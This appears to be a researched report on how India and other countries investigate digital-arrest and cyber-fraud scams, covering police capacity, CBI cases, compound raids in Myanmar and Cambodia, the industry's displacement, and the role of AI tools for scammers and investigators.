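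After a fraud, fake recovery agents offer to get the victim's money back for a fee. They already know that the victim can be persuaded to pay, and they may have bought the victim's details from the first gang. OpenAI banned the accounts of scammers who posed as law firms to target such victims. A language model can turn the facts of the first fraud into a convincing case file, and an image generator can produce a fake court order showing the amount lost.

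India's refund system makes these scammers' story believable because banks do hold money for victims, and the real procedure involves an acknowledgement number, an official form and a call from the authorities. A caller who offers to release the money today, without a trip to the police station, may sound more helpful than the police. Victims who get such a call can check their complaint's status on the NCRP or call 1930 themselves.

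## Police capacity to investigate fraud

A bank can freeze stolen money without knowing who stole it. To charge someone, police have to connect a real person to the bank account, the phone or the messages, and then prove that this person took part in the fraud, which takes far longer than freezing the money.

### From complaint to trial

After registering an FIR, a police station assigns an officer to the case. If the case falls under the Information Technology Act, which covers impersonation by computer, that officer must be at least an inspector. A station with many constables but only one inspector can therefore run short of investigators for these cases.

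The officer asks banks who opened the accounts that received the money and which devices logged in to them. Telecom operators can say who bought a SIM card, whom the user called and roughly where the phone was. They must keep call records for two years, after which the records may no longer be available. The name on a mule account is weaker evidence than a handset that logged in to several such accounts, or a commission paid to a suspect.

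After an arrest in India, police file a charge sheet setting out the accusations and the evidence. If they take longer than 60 days, or 90 for the most serious offences, a suspect in custody becomes entitled to bail. Indian banks can supply records within that time, but foreign governments rarely do. Investigators therefore have a reason to charge the people who handled the accounts before the organisers.

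According to IDR's *Cybercrime and women*, Indian police had turned 2.2% of 8.2 million cybercrime complaints of all kinds into first information reports (FIRs) by December 2025. The Mainstream's *Low FIR conversion rate raises concerns as cybercrime complaints surge in India* gives a range of 1–3%. These percentages may understate how many complaints police look into, because one FIR can cover many victims of the same gang.

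Cases are harder to follow after the FIR. The NCRB publishes yearly tables of charge sheets and convictions for registered cybercrime, but convictions often come from FIRs registered in earlier years, and complaints that never became FIRs don't appear at all. Dividing one year's convictions by that year's FIRs therefore does not give a victim's chance of seeing anyone convicted. A better measure would follow every complaint from one month until police closed it or a court gave a verdict. That would need data from every state, because policing in India is a state matter. Deccan Chronicle's *Cyber Fraud Cases* reports that Bandi Sanjay Kumar, a junior home minister, told parliament in July 2026 that the states handle arrests and charge sheets.

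The number of trained investigators is also unclear. The Home Ministry said in 2025 that its online training portal, CyTrain, had issued more than 82,000 certificates to police officers, but one officer can earn several, and few certificate holders are likely to investigate cybercrime full-time. CyberPeace's *India's cybercrime surge signals a growing digital security challenge* lists a lack of forensic facilities among the system's weak points. An officer who seizes a suspect's phone may have to wait for a laboratory to examine it before learning who else was involved.

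A parliamentary committee found in August 2025 that India's cybercrime provisions were spread across several statutes, which caused problems for police and courts. It recommended a single law (PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*). Clearer definitions in such a law could reduce disputes about which charge to bring, but would not add investigators.

### Automatic FIRs for large losses

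In May 2025 India's government began to remove the first obstacle, which is getting police to register a case. Any police station can register a "zero FIR" for a crime committed anywhere and pass it to the station with jurisdiction. The new e-Zero FIR system does this automatically when someone reports a large financial loss on the NCRP or through the 1930 helpline. According to home minister Amit Shah's website, the pilot in Delhi connected the NCRP to the city's electronic FIR system and the national police database. The pilot's threshold was a loss of Rs 10 lakh.

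The victim then has three days to visit a police station and convert the zero FIR into a regular one. Someone who has just spent days taking orders from fake police officers may be reluctant to go.

By late July 2026, 18 states and union territories had registered over 12,000 e-Zero FIRs, according to ThePrint's *Over 12,000 e-Zero FIRs registered in a year* (2026). Delhi registered 6,115 and Chandigarh 4,174, together about 85% of the total. Maharashtra, the state with the highest reported losses in the first half of the year, registered 131. Chandigarh has little more than a million people, so the counts depend on more than the amount of fraud.

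States set their own thresholds for automatically registering e-Zero FIRs and joined the system at different times. Godha (2026), in *Rajasthan Police To Auto-Register e-Zero FIRs For Cyber Frauds Above ₹1 Lakh*, reports that Rajasthan lowered its threshold from Rs 5 lakh to Rs 1 lakh in July. The state's count of e-Zero FIRs, 251 at the time, should rise quickly even if fraud does not.

An e-Zero FIR saves victims from having to argue with police at the station and lets police start requesting records sooner. It also adds to police workload, since Delhi's total averages about 14 new cases a day, each involving a large loss and often money moved through several banks. Kumar's figures cover registrations, so they don't show how many victims confirmed their FIR or how many cases led to an arrest.

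### The Supreme Court's digital arrest case

India's Supreme Court opened a case in October 2025, after a couple from Ambala, Haryana, wrote to it in September. Callers posing as investigators and judges had used forged Supreme Court orders to take the couple's life savings over two weeks (Supreme Court of India, 2025). Outlook Money's *Digital arrest frauds* (2025) puts the loss at Rs 1.05 crore (about $115,000), while Business Standard gives Rs 1.5 crore. The Court asked the states for details of similar frauds and asked whether the CBI had the staff and technical means to investigate them.

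On 1 December 2025 India's Supreme Court put the CBI in charge of investigating digital arrest scams across the country. The CBI normally needs a state's consent to investigate there, so the judges asked states including West Bengal, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Telangana to give it (The Hitavada's *SC entrusts CBI with pan-India probe into digital arrest cases* (2025)). Oneindia's *Supreme Court Gives CBI Full Charge of Nationwide ‘Digital Arrest’ Scam Probe* adds that the CBI could investigate bankers for corruption and seek help from Interpol.

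The CBI set a threshold of Rs 10 crore (about $1.1 million) for taking cases, and by February 2026 it had identified only three, in Gujarat and Delhi. The Gujarat and Delhi governments still had to give permission, and the Supreme Court told them to do so within a week (Supreme Court of India, *In Re*, 2026).

By August the CBI had registered ten digital arrest cases and several connected ones. SCC Online's *From RBI SOPs to a Call “Kill Switch”* describes one investigation in which the CBI had found 238 victims and 67 first-layer accounts and searched 93 locations in 16 states. A government committee had asked the CBI to consider lowering its Rs 10 crore threshold, and to add together the losses of victims of the same network. The second change could matter more, because a gang that avoids very rich targets could defraud hundreds of people without any single loss reaching the threshold.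 In the first eight months of 2026, people filed 21,928 digital arrest complaints with losses of over Rs 647 crore, according to Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court seeks bank liability for digital arrest fraud losses* (2026). The average loss was about Rs 3 lakh, so it would take more than 300 losses of that size to reach Rs 10 crore.

Reported digital arrests have fallen sharply, from 123,672 complaints in 2024 to 58,239 in 2025 and 16,377 in the first half of 2026. The monthly average fell by almost three-quarters between 2024 and the first half of 2026, to about 2,730, but the fall seems to have stopped for now, as complaints averaged 2,780 a month in July and August. The way complaints are classified may also have changed. *Cybercrime saw 24% spike in 2025* put digital arrest at 6% of that year's fraud cases, which would be about 144,000 complaints, more than twice the number given to the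 Court.

Police work is only one possible reason for the fall. Public warnings reached people who might otherwise have believed the callers, phone companies blocked numbers, and gangs may have turned to other scams. There were only ten CBI cases and tens of thousands of complaints, so arrests are unlikely to explain most of the fall.

At the end of November 2026 the Court was still issuing interim orders in the case. In August only 14 states had formally set up a cybercrime coordination centre, and the judges gave the others four weeks to do so. They also asked officials to study a "kill switch" that would end audio and video calls after a certain time. This could interrupt a digital arrest that lasts for days, but the scammers could call again. In October the Court ordered WhatsApp and similar companies to propose their own measures. WhatsApp said it had acted against 9,400 accounts and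 was developing software to warn users about suspicious ones (The Pioneer's *SC asks WhatsApp, others to list measures to prevent digital arrest*).

The judges' impatience puts suspects who have not been tried at risk. Roy, in *Digital arrest scamsters must be dealt with ruthlessly*, quotes the Chief Justice as saying that any legal scope to "punish them before trial" should be used. This was a remark in court, not an order, but suspects in these cases are often account holders, and police can mistake someone whose account was hijacked by a gang for one of its members.

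### A Delhi fraud and an account in Kashmir

Scammers posing as police and judicial officers video-called an older woman in Delhi, told her she was under investigation and took Rs 1.6 crore (about $175,000) from her. Delhi Police handled the case until the Supreme Court transferred it to the Central Bureau of Investigation, which registered it in January 2026.

Investigators traced the money to a business account in Pulwama, Kashmir. The CBI arrested the firm's owner and alleges that a deputy manager at Axis Bank received part of the money for helping to move it on. In August it filed a charge sheet against both men for offences including conspiracy and cheating, according to IANS's *CBI charge sheets bank officer, firm owner* (2026). They have yet to stand trial. Investigators believe that a criminal network in Southeast Asia organised the fraud, but neither man is described as one of its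 leaders.

The case went from registration to a charge sheet in seven months, which is quick for one that spans India. But the victim had lost less than a fifth of the CBI's usual minimum, and the agency took the case only because the Court intervened. If the case had not been transferred, officers from Delhi would have had to pursue the account themselves.

The CBI's largest cases have so far led only to the arrest of people accused of helping to move the money. *CBI arrests 5 more in digital arrest crackdown* (Singh, 2026) describes three frauds with combined losses of more than Rs 42 crore, in which the victims spent between one and three months under digital arrest. All eight people arrested by September allegedly received or moved the money, or arranged accounts for it. One man in Haryana had passed on Rs 1.95 crore the day it arrived.

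Three of the suspects had allegedly infected an account holder's phone with an app that intercepted the bank's text messages and let them make payments without the holder's knowledge. Bank records alone would have pointed to the account holder, so investigators had to examine the phone to learn who had controlled the money.

### Borders within India and beyond

Police from one Indian state can investigate in another, but they need local officers' help to find and arrest a suspect, and usually a magistrate's permission to bring the suspect back to the investigating state. A city police station could manage this for one account in Kashmir, but 67 accounts spread across the country would require dozens of trips. Each local force would also have to spend time on a crime whose victim lives elsewhere.

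Indian police have no powers in a foreign state. Interpol can pass information between police forces and circulate a request to locate someone, but it can't order an arrest or search a compound. To get evidence that an Indian court can use, an investigator normally needs mutual legal assistance, a formal request from one government to another. The investigator sets out the suspected crime and the records needed, and the Home Ministry sends the request abroad. Authorities there check it against their own law, and may need a court order before they collect the evidence and send it back. An Indian court can also issue a letter of request.

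A small mistake in a request can restart the process. In 2013 a review group appointed by the US president found that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. Even if the average has since halved, an answer would arrive long after the deadline for Indian police to charge a suspect in custody.

Phone evidence may also lead abroad. In another case, according to the prosecution's account recorded by Delhi High Court (2026), someone posing as a surveillance officer contacted a Delhi resident on WhatsApp from an Indian number, then added other callers, including a supposed CBI officer. An Indian operator could identify who bought the SIM, but the caller could have been in Cambodia. WhatsApp might have login records that help locate the device, but it can't read the encrypted messages, so the best copy is often on the victim's phone. American companies can give foreign police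 some account data directly but generally need an American court order to disclose message contents. Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States that let their authorities send certain orders straight to the companies, which avoids much of the delay.

To have an organiser extradited, police must also know who the organiser is and where to find them. The conduct normally has to be a crime in both countries, and some states don't extradite their own citizens. Several countries may also want the same person. Cambodia sent Chen Zhi to China, although American prosecutors had indicted him. India could build a strong case against a compound's owner and still never bring it to trial.

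### Police staffing in England and Wales

Like India, England and Wales assign few police to fraud. The official crime survey there estimated 4.2 million frauds against adults in the year to March 2025, about 45% of its headline crime total. The British government's 2023 *Fraud Strategy* put fraud's share of police resources at less than 1%. These figures are from different years, but the years are too close to explain the gap. It would not be sensible to match the two shares, though, because a murder takes more work than a small card fraud that the bank has already refunded.

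Few fraud cases reach court in Britain. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for parliament, found in *Progress Combatting Fraud* (2022) that 4,816 frauds led to a charge or summons in the year to March 2022, down from 6,402 five years earlier.

In England and Wales, a national centre collects fraud reports and sends the more promising ones to local forces. The police inspectorate examined 11 forces for *Fraud: Time to Choose* (2019) and found that one had filed 96% of the cases it received without investigating them further. The inspectorate reviewed the subject again in 2021 and concluded that too little had changed. A central portal can sort complaints, as India's does, but local commanders still have to decide whether to assign officers to frauds run from abroad or to local crimes such as burglary.

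### How victims get passed between agencies

*'Oh We Can't Actually Do Anything About That'* (2020), an Australian study by the criminologist Cassandra Cross, draws on interviews with 80 people who had each lost at least A$10,000 to online fraud. Many had gone from one agency to another. A local station might send them to the federal police, who sent them back, or tell them that nothing could be done because the offender was overseas. Mark Button and colleagues at the University of Portsmouth had earlier described agencies in England and Wales passing victims around in a similar way.

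The Australian interviews are about a decade old, and the interviewees, who had lost large sums and reported the losses, were probably more persistent than most victims. The interviews are better evidence of why victims give up than of how often they do so today. India's 1930 helpline and e-Zero FIR address part of this problem by giving victims one place to start. A case can still stall later if the victim's home police and the police where the account holder lives each expect the other to act.

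### When complaints double

Suppose investigators can complete C cases a year and A complaints arrive. If each case covers one complaint, police can complete at most

C / A

of them. The NCRB counted 29,758 registered cyber fraud cases in 2024, while the portal received about 1.92 million fraud complaints. If police could complete every case they registered, which is optimistic, that would be 1.6% of complaints. If complaints doubled and the number of investigators stayed the same, the share would fall to 0.8%. In 2025 complaints rose by a quarter, which alone would have cut it to 1.2%.

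Assuming an investigator can finish 25 cases a year, those 29,758 cases would occupy about 1,190 investigators for a year. Investigating every complaint from 2024 separately would take almost 77,000. Training a few hundred more officers would help the victims whose cases they take, but it would not help the others.

Registering more cases without adding staff creates a backlog. If police can complete 30,000 cases a year and a lower e-Zero FIR threshold brings in 60,000, they will have 60,000 unfinished cases after two years. If they take the oldest cases first, a new victim will then wait two years, by which time telecom operators may have deleted the call records. A lower threshold can therefore help victims register their cases but leave those cases weaker.

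Grouping complaints offers a better way out. If an average case covers g victims of the same gang, police can deal with up to

g × C / A

of all complaints. With ten victims per case, the 2024 share rises from 1.6% to about 16%. Larger cases take longer, so C would fall, but investigators would need to identify the gang and search its premises only once. The CBI could not have handled its 238 victims nearly as well in 238 separate cases.

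The effect of AI therefore depends on who uses it. If chat software helps an existing gang defraud twice as many people, both A and g can double, and police who find that gang still cover the same share of complaints. If cheap software lets many new teams of 15 people start scamming, police have more gangs to find, and grouping complaints helps much less.

### What AI changes for investigators

AI makes it harder to link complaints to the same gang, even when the number of gangs stays the same. Investigators can do this through a repeated script, an odd phrase or a familiar voice, but a language model can write each message differently, and a voice changer can make one caller sound like several. A face on a recorded video call may belong to someone who had nothing to do with the fraud.

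Payments are harder to disguise than callers because they go to an account or a digital wallet. Links between accounts can connect victims who heard different stories. Scammers' use of AI can also leave new evidence, such as prompts and translated chats on a seized computer.

Other obstacles have little to do with AI. The deputy manager in the Axis Bank case is accused of taking money to help the gang, which software for detecting fake voices would not have caught. A state government can still withhold consent, a foreign government can ignore a request, and a well-connected landlord can protect a compound. These obstacles matter most at the top of the network, where investigators have made the least progress.

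Police can also use AI, and some uses look promising, such as translating seized chats or matching account numbers across complaints. By February 2026, about 26 of 53 Indian banks had adopted MuleHunter.AI, which detects mule accounts, but adoption figures don't show how well such tools work. To judge MuleHunter.AI, investigators would need to know how many of the accounts it flagged were mule accounts and how many mule accounts it missed.

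In *No Man's Hand* (2024), Ian Adams and colleagues randomly gave some police officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, software that drafted reports from body-camera recordings. Across 755 reports by 85 officers, the software did not make report writing faster. Models have improved greatly since then, and fraud files are different from patrol reports, but the result is still a reason to time the whole task, including the officer's checking and corrections, before assuming that such software saves time.

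An experiment closer to fraud work had better results. In *Send to Which Account?*, Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025) used language models to pose as victims and talk to real scammers. Over five months, the system started more than 2,600 conversations, and about 32% of the scammers it engaged disclosed useful details such as mule accounts. Only about half replied to the first message, but the system still obtained several hundred leads without a real person losing money first.

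Banks could use such leads to block accounts within minutes. Police would gain less, because each account number gives the same investigators another lead to follow, and the account holder may be a student who rented out the account for a few thousand rupees.

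## Raids on compounds and where the industry moves

Police who raid a compound can stop hundreds of workers at once without first tracing anyone's payments. They can seize phones, computers and satellite dishes, and people held there by force get a chance to go home. The landlord loses rent while the buildings stay empty.

A raid on a compound misses much of what a scam company needs. Its money is in digital wallets, and its owner may live in another country. Managers who get a warning can leave before the police arrive, and they still know how to run a team, which launderers to call and where to recruit. If the company stores its chats online, a worker elsewhere could even take over a victim's conversation under the same persona. Police are left to arrest mostly junior workers, who may never have met the owner. Cambodia's top anti-scam official has described organisers who operate far beyond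 the reach of local police, according to The Star's *‘The masterminds are abroad’* (2026).

### Myanmar's border crackdown

Myanmar's military government began a large campaign against scam compounds in October 2025, eight months after a crackdown in which about 7,000 people left compounds near the Thai border. The earlier crackdown had not stopped the industry from growing. Using satellite images, C4ADS found that 14 of 21 compounds around Myawaddy had expanded or started new construction since January 2025 (Kinetz, 2025, *Myanmar Declares a ‘Zero Tolerance’ Policy for Cyberscams*).

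This time troops raided KK Park and spent weeks demolishing it. The Centre for Information Resilience, a London nonprofit, checked the first wave of demolition, which the government called complete, and found 31 buildings flattened and at least 78 partly damaged. On 4 December most of the site still looked wholly or partly intact. On 13 December the government said it had destroyed 413 buildings and would clear the other 222. Demolition continued, and little was standing by January 2026, so the official count was probably premature.

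Only about 1,500 of KK Park's workers had reached Thailand through official channels by mid-December, or 5% of the 30,000 people thought to be in the compound a year earlier. Workers told Kinetz that one company took dozens of workers and their equipment to Huanya, another compound in the area, and restarted a gold investment scam targeting older American men. They said more than 200 African workers went to another compound, Apollo.

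The International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking charity, used phone data to find that some devices active in KK Park shortly before the raid were active in January 2026 at Hpakalu, an emerging site, according to Associated Press' *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*. The charity also used satellite images to identify 25 compounds in Myanmar that had appeared or grown significantly since October 2025. Associated Press' summary of its findings describes all 25 as new, but some may be older sites that expanded.

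The Centre for Information Resilience reports that another Myawaddy compound, Qingsong Park, expanded rapidly after the clearance of KK Park. But the images it compares date from April and November 2025, so much of the building work may have been done before the October raid.

Companies have kept moving since then. In July 2026 the government announced that it had demolished 69 buildings at Shwe Kokko, another large scam site. Residents dismissed this as political theatre, according to Burma News International's *Scam Operations Persist in Myanmar’s Myawaddy Despite Junta’s Staged Crackdowns*. Later that month, airstrikes south of Myawaddy led thousands of foreign scam workers to move to the headquarters village of the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army (DKBA), an armed group that controls territory there (Burma News International's *Thousands of Foreign Telecom Scam Workers Relocate Amid Junta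 Airstrikes in Myawaddy*). Near the Chinese border, a 2023 offensive by ethnic armed groups caused scam groups to disperse deeper into Shan State, according to Shan Herald Agency for News' *Cyber Scam Hubs Expand Across Shan State Despite Crackdown* (2026).

Demolition can also destroy evidence. State television showed a steamroller crushing rows of scammers' computers, although a state newspaper said the authorities had collected all the evidence properly. In November 2025 the Karen National Union, a rebel group, captured a compound called Shunda Park and gave Thai investigators phones, bank cards and computers from it. This evidence could lead police to the company's owners.

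### Cambodia's campaign

Cambodia began its campaign in July 2025 with a nine-point directive, and the government vowed to fire officials who failed to stop scam centres. In March 2026 parliament passed a law with sentences of up to life in prison. In August the government's anti-scam commission told foreign diplomats that it had eradicated large-scale scam operations. ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026) gives the commission's figures for July 2025 to 20 August 2026.

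| What the commission counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected locations investigated | 793 |
| Sites raided | 624 |
| Suspects detained | Nearly 30,000 |
| Suspects arrested and held before trial | 3,477 |
| Foreigners "rescued and deported" | 58,266 |

The raids led to an average of about 48 detentions each, far fewer than the number of people in a large compound, so many of the sites were probably small or mostly empty when police arrived. Police detained about nine people for every suspect held before trial. The figure for people "rescued and deported" does not show how many the authorities treated as victims.

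Amnesty International had published a very different account in June. Its researchers had identified 86 compounds by the end of April and found evidence that the state had intervened at only 24, according to Reuters' *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026). The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026) notes that Amnesty had counted 53 compounds a year earlier. Some of the additional 33 may have existed before the campaign, so the increase doesn't show how many compounds opened during it.

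Amnesty International's *Cambodia* (2026) alleges that police collusion helped compounds avoid raids. Kiripost's *Amnesty International Links Cambodian Security Firms, Military and Police to Scam Compounds* reports that the organisation linked serving soldiers or police to 22 of the 86 sites. Khaosod English's *Cambodia vowed to fire officials who failed to stop scam centres* (2026) found that nearly a year after the directive, it remained unclear which officials the government had held accountable.

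The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Amnesty's count ended almost four months before the government's. Mark Taylor, who once headed an anti-trafficking programme in Cambodia, rejected the claim in August that all scamming had ended. But he said in September that the government had closed most of the large compounds, according to ABC News' *Cambodia says it has dismantled scam compounds* (2026). Blue Dragon, a charity based in Vietnam, reported a drastic fall in calls from trafficked people. Taylor's concession and the fall in calls are better evidence of closures than the official totals.

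They don't support the broader claim that no compounds remained. *Divided Lands* (Fauveaud and Kemp, 2026) draws on field research at eight locations in Cambodia. In May 2026 the research team saw small groups of scammers using emptied centres in Poipet at night, with no lights visible from outside. A scam worker in Bavet, on the Vietnamese border, told the team that police raided small places with "no tycoons to protect them". That is one worker's opinion, but it fits Amnesty's findings.

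Local people also lose their jobs when compounds close. A man near the border town of Prum estimated that 70% of people in his village worked in the town, where casinos and scam centres were major employers. Residents with no other income may welcome the next scam operation.

### Where the companies went

Police have since found scam operations in many other countries. The cases below come from Le's reporting on Sri Lanka and Vietnam, IANS's *Chinese scam networks shift operations from Cambodia to Madagascar amid crackdown* (2026), and Ghosh's commentary on Pakistan, *As Southeast Asia cracks down on scammers, a new base emerges* (2026).

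| Country | What the authorities did | Evidence of a move |
|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | Arrested over 1,000 foreigners between January and May 2026 | Officials and researchers blame groups leaving Cambodia and Myanmar |
| Vietnam | Charged 88 foreigners over one hotel in October 2026 | The group's equipment and data came from Cambodia |
| Madagascar | Closed 13 compounds in August and September 2026 | Workers described a transfer from Cambodia |
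| Pakistan | Detained 130 Malaysians in one raid | The workers were foreign, but their previous workplace is unclear |

The Vietnamese case is the strongest evidence of movement because police linked the equipment to Cambodia. Arrests are weaker evidence, since they also rise when police look harder. Still, Sri Lanka has features that would attract a relocating company, such as relaxed visa rules, good telecommunications and relatively weak enforcement against cybercrime. Police reports and job advertisements point to further operations in countries such as Timor-Leste, Nigeria and Croatia.

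An FBI court document describes three Brazilians who answered online job advertisements, worked in a Cambodian compound and moved to Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, in May 2026. It attributes the move partly to fighting between Cambodia and Thailand and partly to Cambodian police action. The US Justice Department believes that another group set up compounds in Madagascar in early 2025, before Cambodia's campaign began, and had probably left Cambodia because of earlier police action.

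In 2025 Benedikt Hofmann of UNODC described the scam industry's spread as both natural growth and a hedge against disruption in Southeast Asia (Scoop, *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*). A company that already has a second base can move people there quickly when police close the first. But the second base might have grown anyway, so researchers can't attribute all of the activity there to the raid.

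New host countries can have the same problems as the old ones. Madagascar extradited 148 Chinese nationals to China, but another 11 detainees walked out of prison in August, and the head of the prison service then faced allegations. About 20 people from other African countries were still in custody, although preliminary findings suggested that some were trafficking victims.

### Hotels and small teams

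Scam centres have moved into villas and other properties, which has made the Cambodian authorities' work "much harder", according to Seong Jae Shin, a UNODC analyst quoted in Fortune. A large compound takes months to build and is visible on satellite images, whereas a hotel already has beds, electricity and internet, and foreign guests there don't look unusual.

The group in Thanh Hoa rented its hotel from June 2026 and ran romance scams against people in Japan, China, Taiwan, the United States, India and South Korea. Of the 88 foreigners charged, most were Chinese, 28 were Indian, nine were Cambodian, one was from Malaysia and one was from Myanmar. Twenty-two had entered Vietnam illegally and 21 had no passport, so they were soon caught.

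The police estimate of nearly $2 million in takings works out to about $5,600 per person per month if the group operated for four months. At that rate, 15 people would take in about $85,000 a month, more than 20 times the lowest estimated start-up cost. The police may have missed some of the money, and a new team might earn much less, but a small team could still recover its start-up costs even if police closed it within months.

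Smaller sites also mean more work for police. If all 30,000 people once thought to be in KK Park had joined teams of 15, police would have to find 2,000 places. But each small team has to find its own premises and workers, and it may lack the political protection that a compound landlord provides. Amerhauser and Goodwin point out that some small centres belong to much larger networks, which could supply premises, workers and protection. Raiding one apartment may have little effect on such a network.

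### Workers stranded by closures

When managers flee or police close a compound, workers can end up without money, documents or a way home. Le reports that Cambodia's campaign left thousands in this position. None of the 73 survivors Amnesty interviewed said the authorities had screened them or recognised them as trafficking victims.

Stranded workers are attractive to scam companies because they already know how to run a romance scam. According to Taylor, owners and managers have tried to recruit them, and some workers consider going back because they have so little. Ugandan survivors told Humanity Research Consultancy that Chinese bosses had also used large joining bonuses to recruit some returnees struggling with debt for work in Madagascar. Paying for workers' flights home and helping with their debts could therefore prevent crime as well as protect them.

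Other workers look for new employers. Humanity Research Consultancy has seen more people on Telegram posting CVs that list the scam teams they have managed, the languages they speak and the countries they have targeted. Le's sources also see more voluntary applicants and fewer trafficked workers filling scam jobs in Cambodia. A company doesn't need guards to stop willing staff from leaving, which makes it more practical to operate from a hotel.

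### Displacement and total output

Criminologists use "displacement" to mean the movement of crime to another place, method or target after enforcement. The most pessimistic version of the theory is that enforcement can't reduce crime because determined offenders will always find another opportunity. The opposing view is that offenders move only when the alternative is worth the extra cost and risk, so enforcement prevents some crimes.

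Research on ordinary crime mostly suggests that preventive measures do not simply move crime elsewhere. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder, such as better locks and street lighting. They found displacement in 26% of observations and the reverse in 27%, with crime also falling in places or against targets that the measure did not cover. Where researchers could compare the amounts, the measures usually prevented more crime than they displaced.

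Scam companies can probably move more easily than burglars, because they can contact the same victims from another country. They are more like websites that charge customers to knock other sites offline. *Booting the Booters* (2019), by Ben Collier and colleagues, found that after the FBI took down 15 of these websites in December 2018, attacks fell for weeks and then recovered. Scam compounds need many more workers than those websites, so they may take longer to restart.

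Documented movement is compatible with a large fall in output. Suppose a raid puts 1,000 workers out of action, and 600 of them restart elsewhere after two months at 80% of their previous productivity. In the first year they produce

600 × 10 × 0.8 = 4,800

worker-months of output, compared with 12,000 without the raid. Researchers could find hundreds of displaced workers and several new sites, although output was 60% lower. If the companies also replace the other 400 workers after four months, at the same reduced productivity, output is about 39% lower. The reduction would shrink further in the second year and disappear once the new teams worked as well as the old ones.

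Shin said of the raided scam centres that "none of the operations stopped". Even if every company survived, many could have lost staff and weeks of work. Nobody has published an estimate of how much money the industry would have taken without the raids, which researchers would need to measure their effect.

UNODC's latest estimate of losses covers 2025, which is too early to capture most of the raids' effect. Indians reported losing about 10% less in the first half of 2026 than in an average half of 2025, but later revisions could erase the difference. Bank checks and public warnings could also explain the drop. A better test would compare cryptocurrency payments to companies in KK Park before and after October 2025 with payments to companies in compounds that the army did not raid.

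The raids probably reduced output for at least a few weeks, because companies lost equipment and had to move people. There is much less reason to believe the reduction lasted. The 25 new or enlarged sites in Myanmar show that companies still expected to make money there.

### Arrests, sanctions and seized money

Raids can be worthwhile even if they do not end the industry. They can free people who are being tortured and interrupt frauds before victims send more money. They also make compounds a riskier investment for landlords. These benefits are larger when police use what they find to pursue the people who own and protect the business.

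In 2026 Cambodia extradited two alleged scam leaders, Chen Zhi and Li Xiong, both influential Chinese-born businessmen with Cambodian citizenship. Such people are harder to replace than junior staff because they have money and political connections. But Taylor told Le that Cambodia's campaign had avoided the vast majority of the bosses who own and manage scam centres. Asialink's *Cambodia’s crackdown on scams needs a concrete and durable strategy* argues that investigations also have to reach landlords, recruiters, financiers and local protectors, or the same people can help a new company open.

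Seizing an owner's money limits what the owner can rebuild. In October 2025 the US Justice Department asked a court to confiscate about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth roughly $15 billion, that it linked to Chen. That is about 13% of UNODC's upper estimate of regional scam losses for 2025. The legal process can take years, and victims must prove their claims before they get anything back. A smaller seizure can also matter. During the Madagascar investigation, American authorities seized about $52 million in cryptocurrency in one day, roughly 26 times what the Thanh Hoa group allegedly took.

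Sanctions freeze a person's assets in the country that imposes them and bar its citizens and companies from doing business with that person. Banks elsewhere often refuse them as customers too. The United States and Britain sanctioned Chen's company, Prince Group, in October 2025. The United States also sanctioned the Karen National Army, another name for the Border Guard Force, in May 2025, and the DKBA in November. Scam companies were still working in DKBA territory the following summer. Sanctions are likely to hurt a businessman with foreign property and bank accounts more than a militia that controls land and can collect rent in cash.

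Two congressional leaders have called on the US to consider sanctions against senior Cambodian politicians over alleged links to scam centres. Sanctions would put pressure on people who can protect a compound, but they could also make the Cambodian government less willing to share evidence or extradite suspects.

### Internet connections and Telegram markets

In February 2025 Thailand cut electricity and internet connections to compounds across the border in Myanmar. Many compounds then turned to Starlink, which provides satellite internet through a small rooftop dish. The Japan Times (2025) reported that nearly 80 dishes were visible on one roof in KK Park. Starlink had no licence in Myanmar, but it ranked as the country's largest internet provider every day from 3 July to 1 October 2025.

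SpaceX, which owns Starlink, later said it had cut off more than 2,500 dishes near suspected scam compounds. The news agency found that at least two compounds were still using Starlink afterwards. A worker at one of them said three of the company's dishes had stopped working but a fourth had not. Between March and June 2026, at least 13 of the 25 new or enlarged sites used Starlink.

By August 2026, compounds south of Myawaddy were switching from Starlink to fibre-optic cable from the town, according to Burma News International's *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails*. Starlink dishes cost 100,000 to 300,000 baht on the black market, compared with a normal price of about 30,000, and one resident said a connection could barely support two phones. The action against Starlink therefore made the companies' work harder and more expensive, but only until they found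 another connection.

A satellite company can locate a dish, so it can cut off service to a compound more precisely than most internet providers can. Cutting off a whole district would be easier, but it would also disconnect clinics, journalists and families in a war zone.

Other internet companies carry the scammers' traffic farther along its route. The Associated Press analysed 202,013 connections from devices at four compounds in Myanmar and found that US-registered companies, including Cogent, AT&T, Oracle and DigitalOcean, had carried one in five.

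The data came from the advertising industry, which collects location records from phones. Each record included a device's coordinates and internet address, and the reporters matched each address to the company responsible for it. C4ADS (2025) had earlier used advertising data to trace devices between scam centres, and warned that it probably saw only part of the activity.

The data have other limits. They cover only devices that share their location, and the reporters had to remove some that had been used for advertising fraud. A worker's private call home can look the same as a scam call, and an American IP address may belong to a VPN server. One in five connections may be more or less than one-fifth of the traffic, because a connection can carry anything from a short message to hours of video. The data are good evidence that compounds used American networks, but they don't show how many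 frauds would stop if the companies running those networks blocked the compounds.

The providers say they can't see what their customers send, but they can investigate an address that appears in many fraud reports. The Finnish company UpCloud reviewed its risk checks after the reporters contacted it. A provider can easily block an address, but the customer can cheaply rent another unless the provider also checks who the customer is.

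Telegram markets are harder to replace because buyers and sellers need to trust each other. In May 2025 Telegram shut down the channels of Huione Guarantee, a huge marketplace for money laundering and scam services. The cryptocurrency-tracing company Elliptic found that much of the trade moved to Tudou Guarantee within weeks. When Tudou stopped trading months later, merchants had to rebuild their reputations again. Repeated closures may disrupt the trade more than a single closure, but job advertisements from Telegram in late October 2026 show that scam companies could still recruit there.

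### Do small teams depend on AI?

Small scam teams were common in Southeast Asia in the early 2010s, long before generative AI. Police pressure, cheap equipment and services for hire could explain the return to small sites even if scammers did not use AI.

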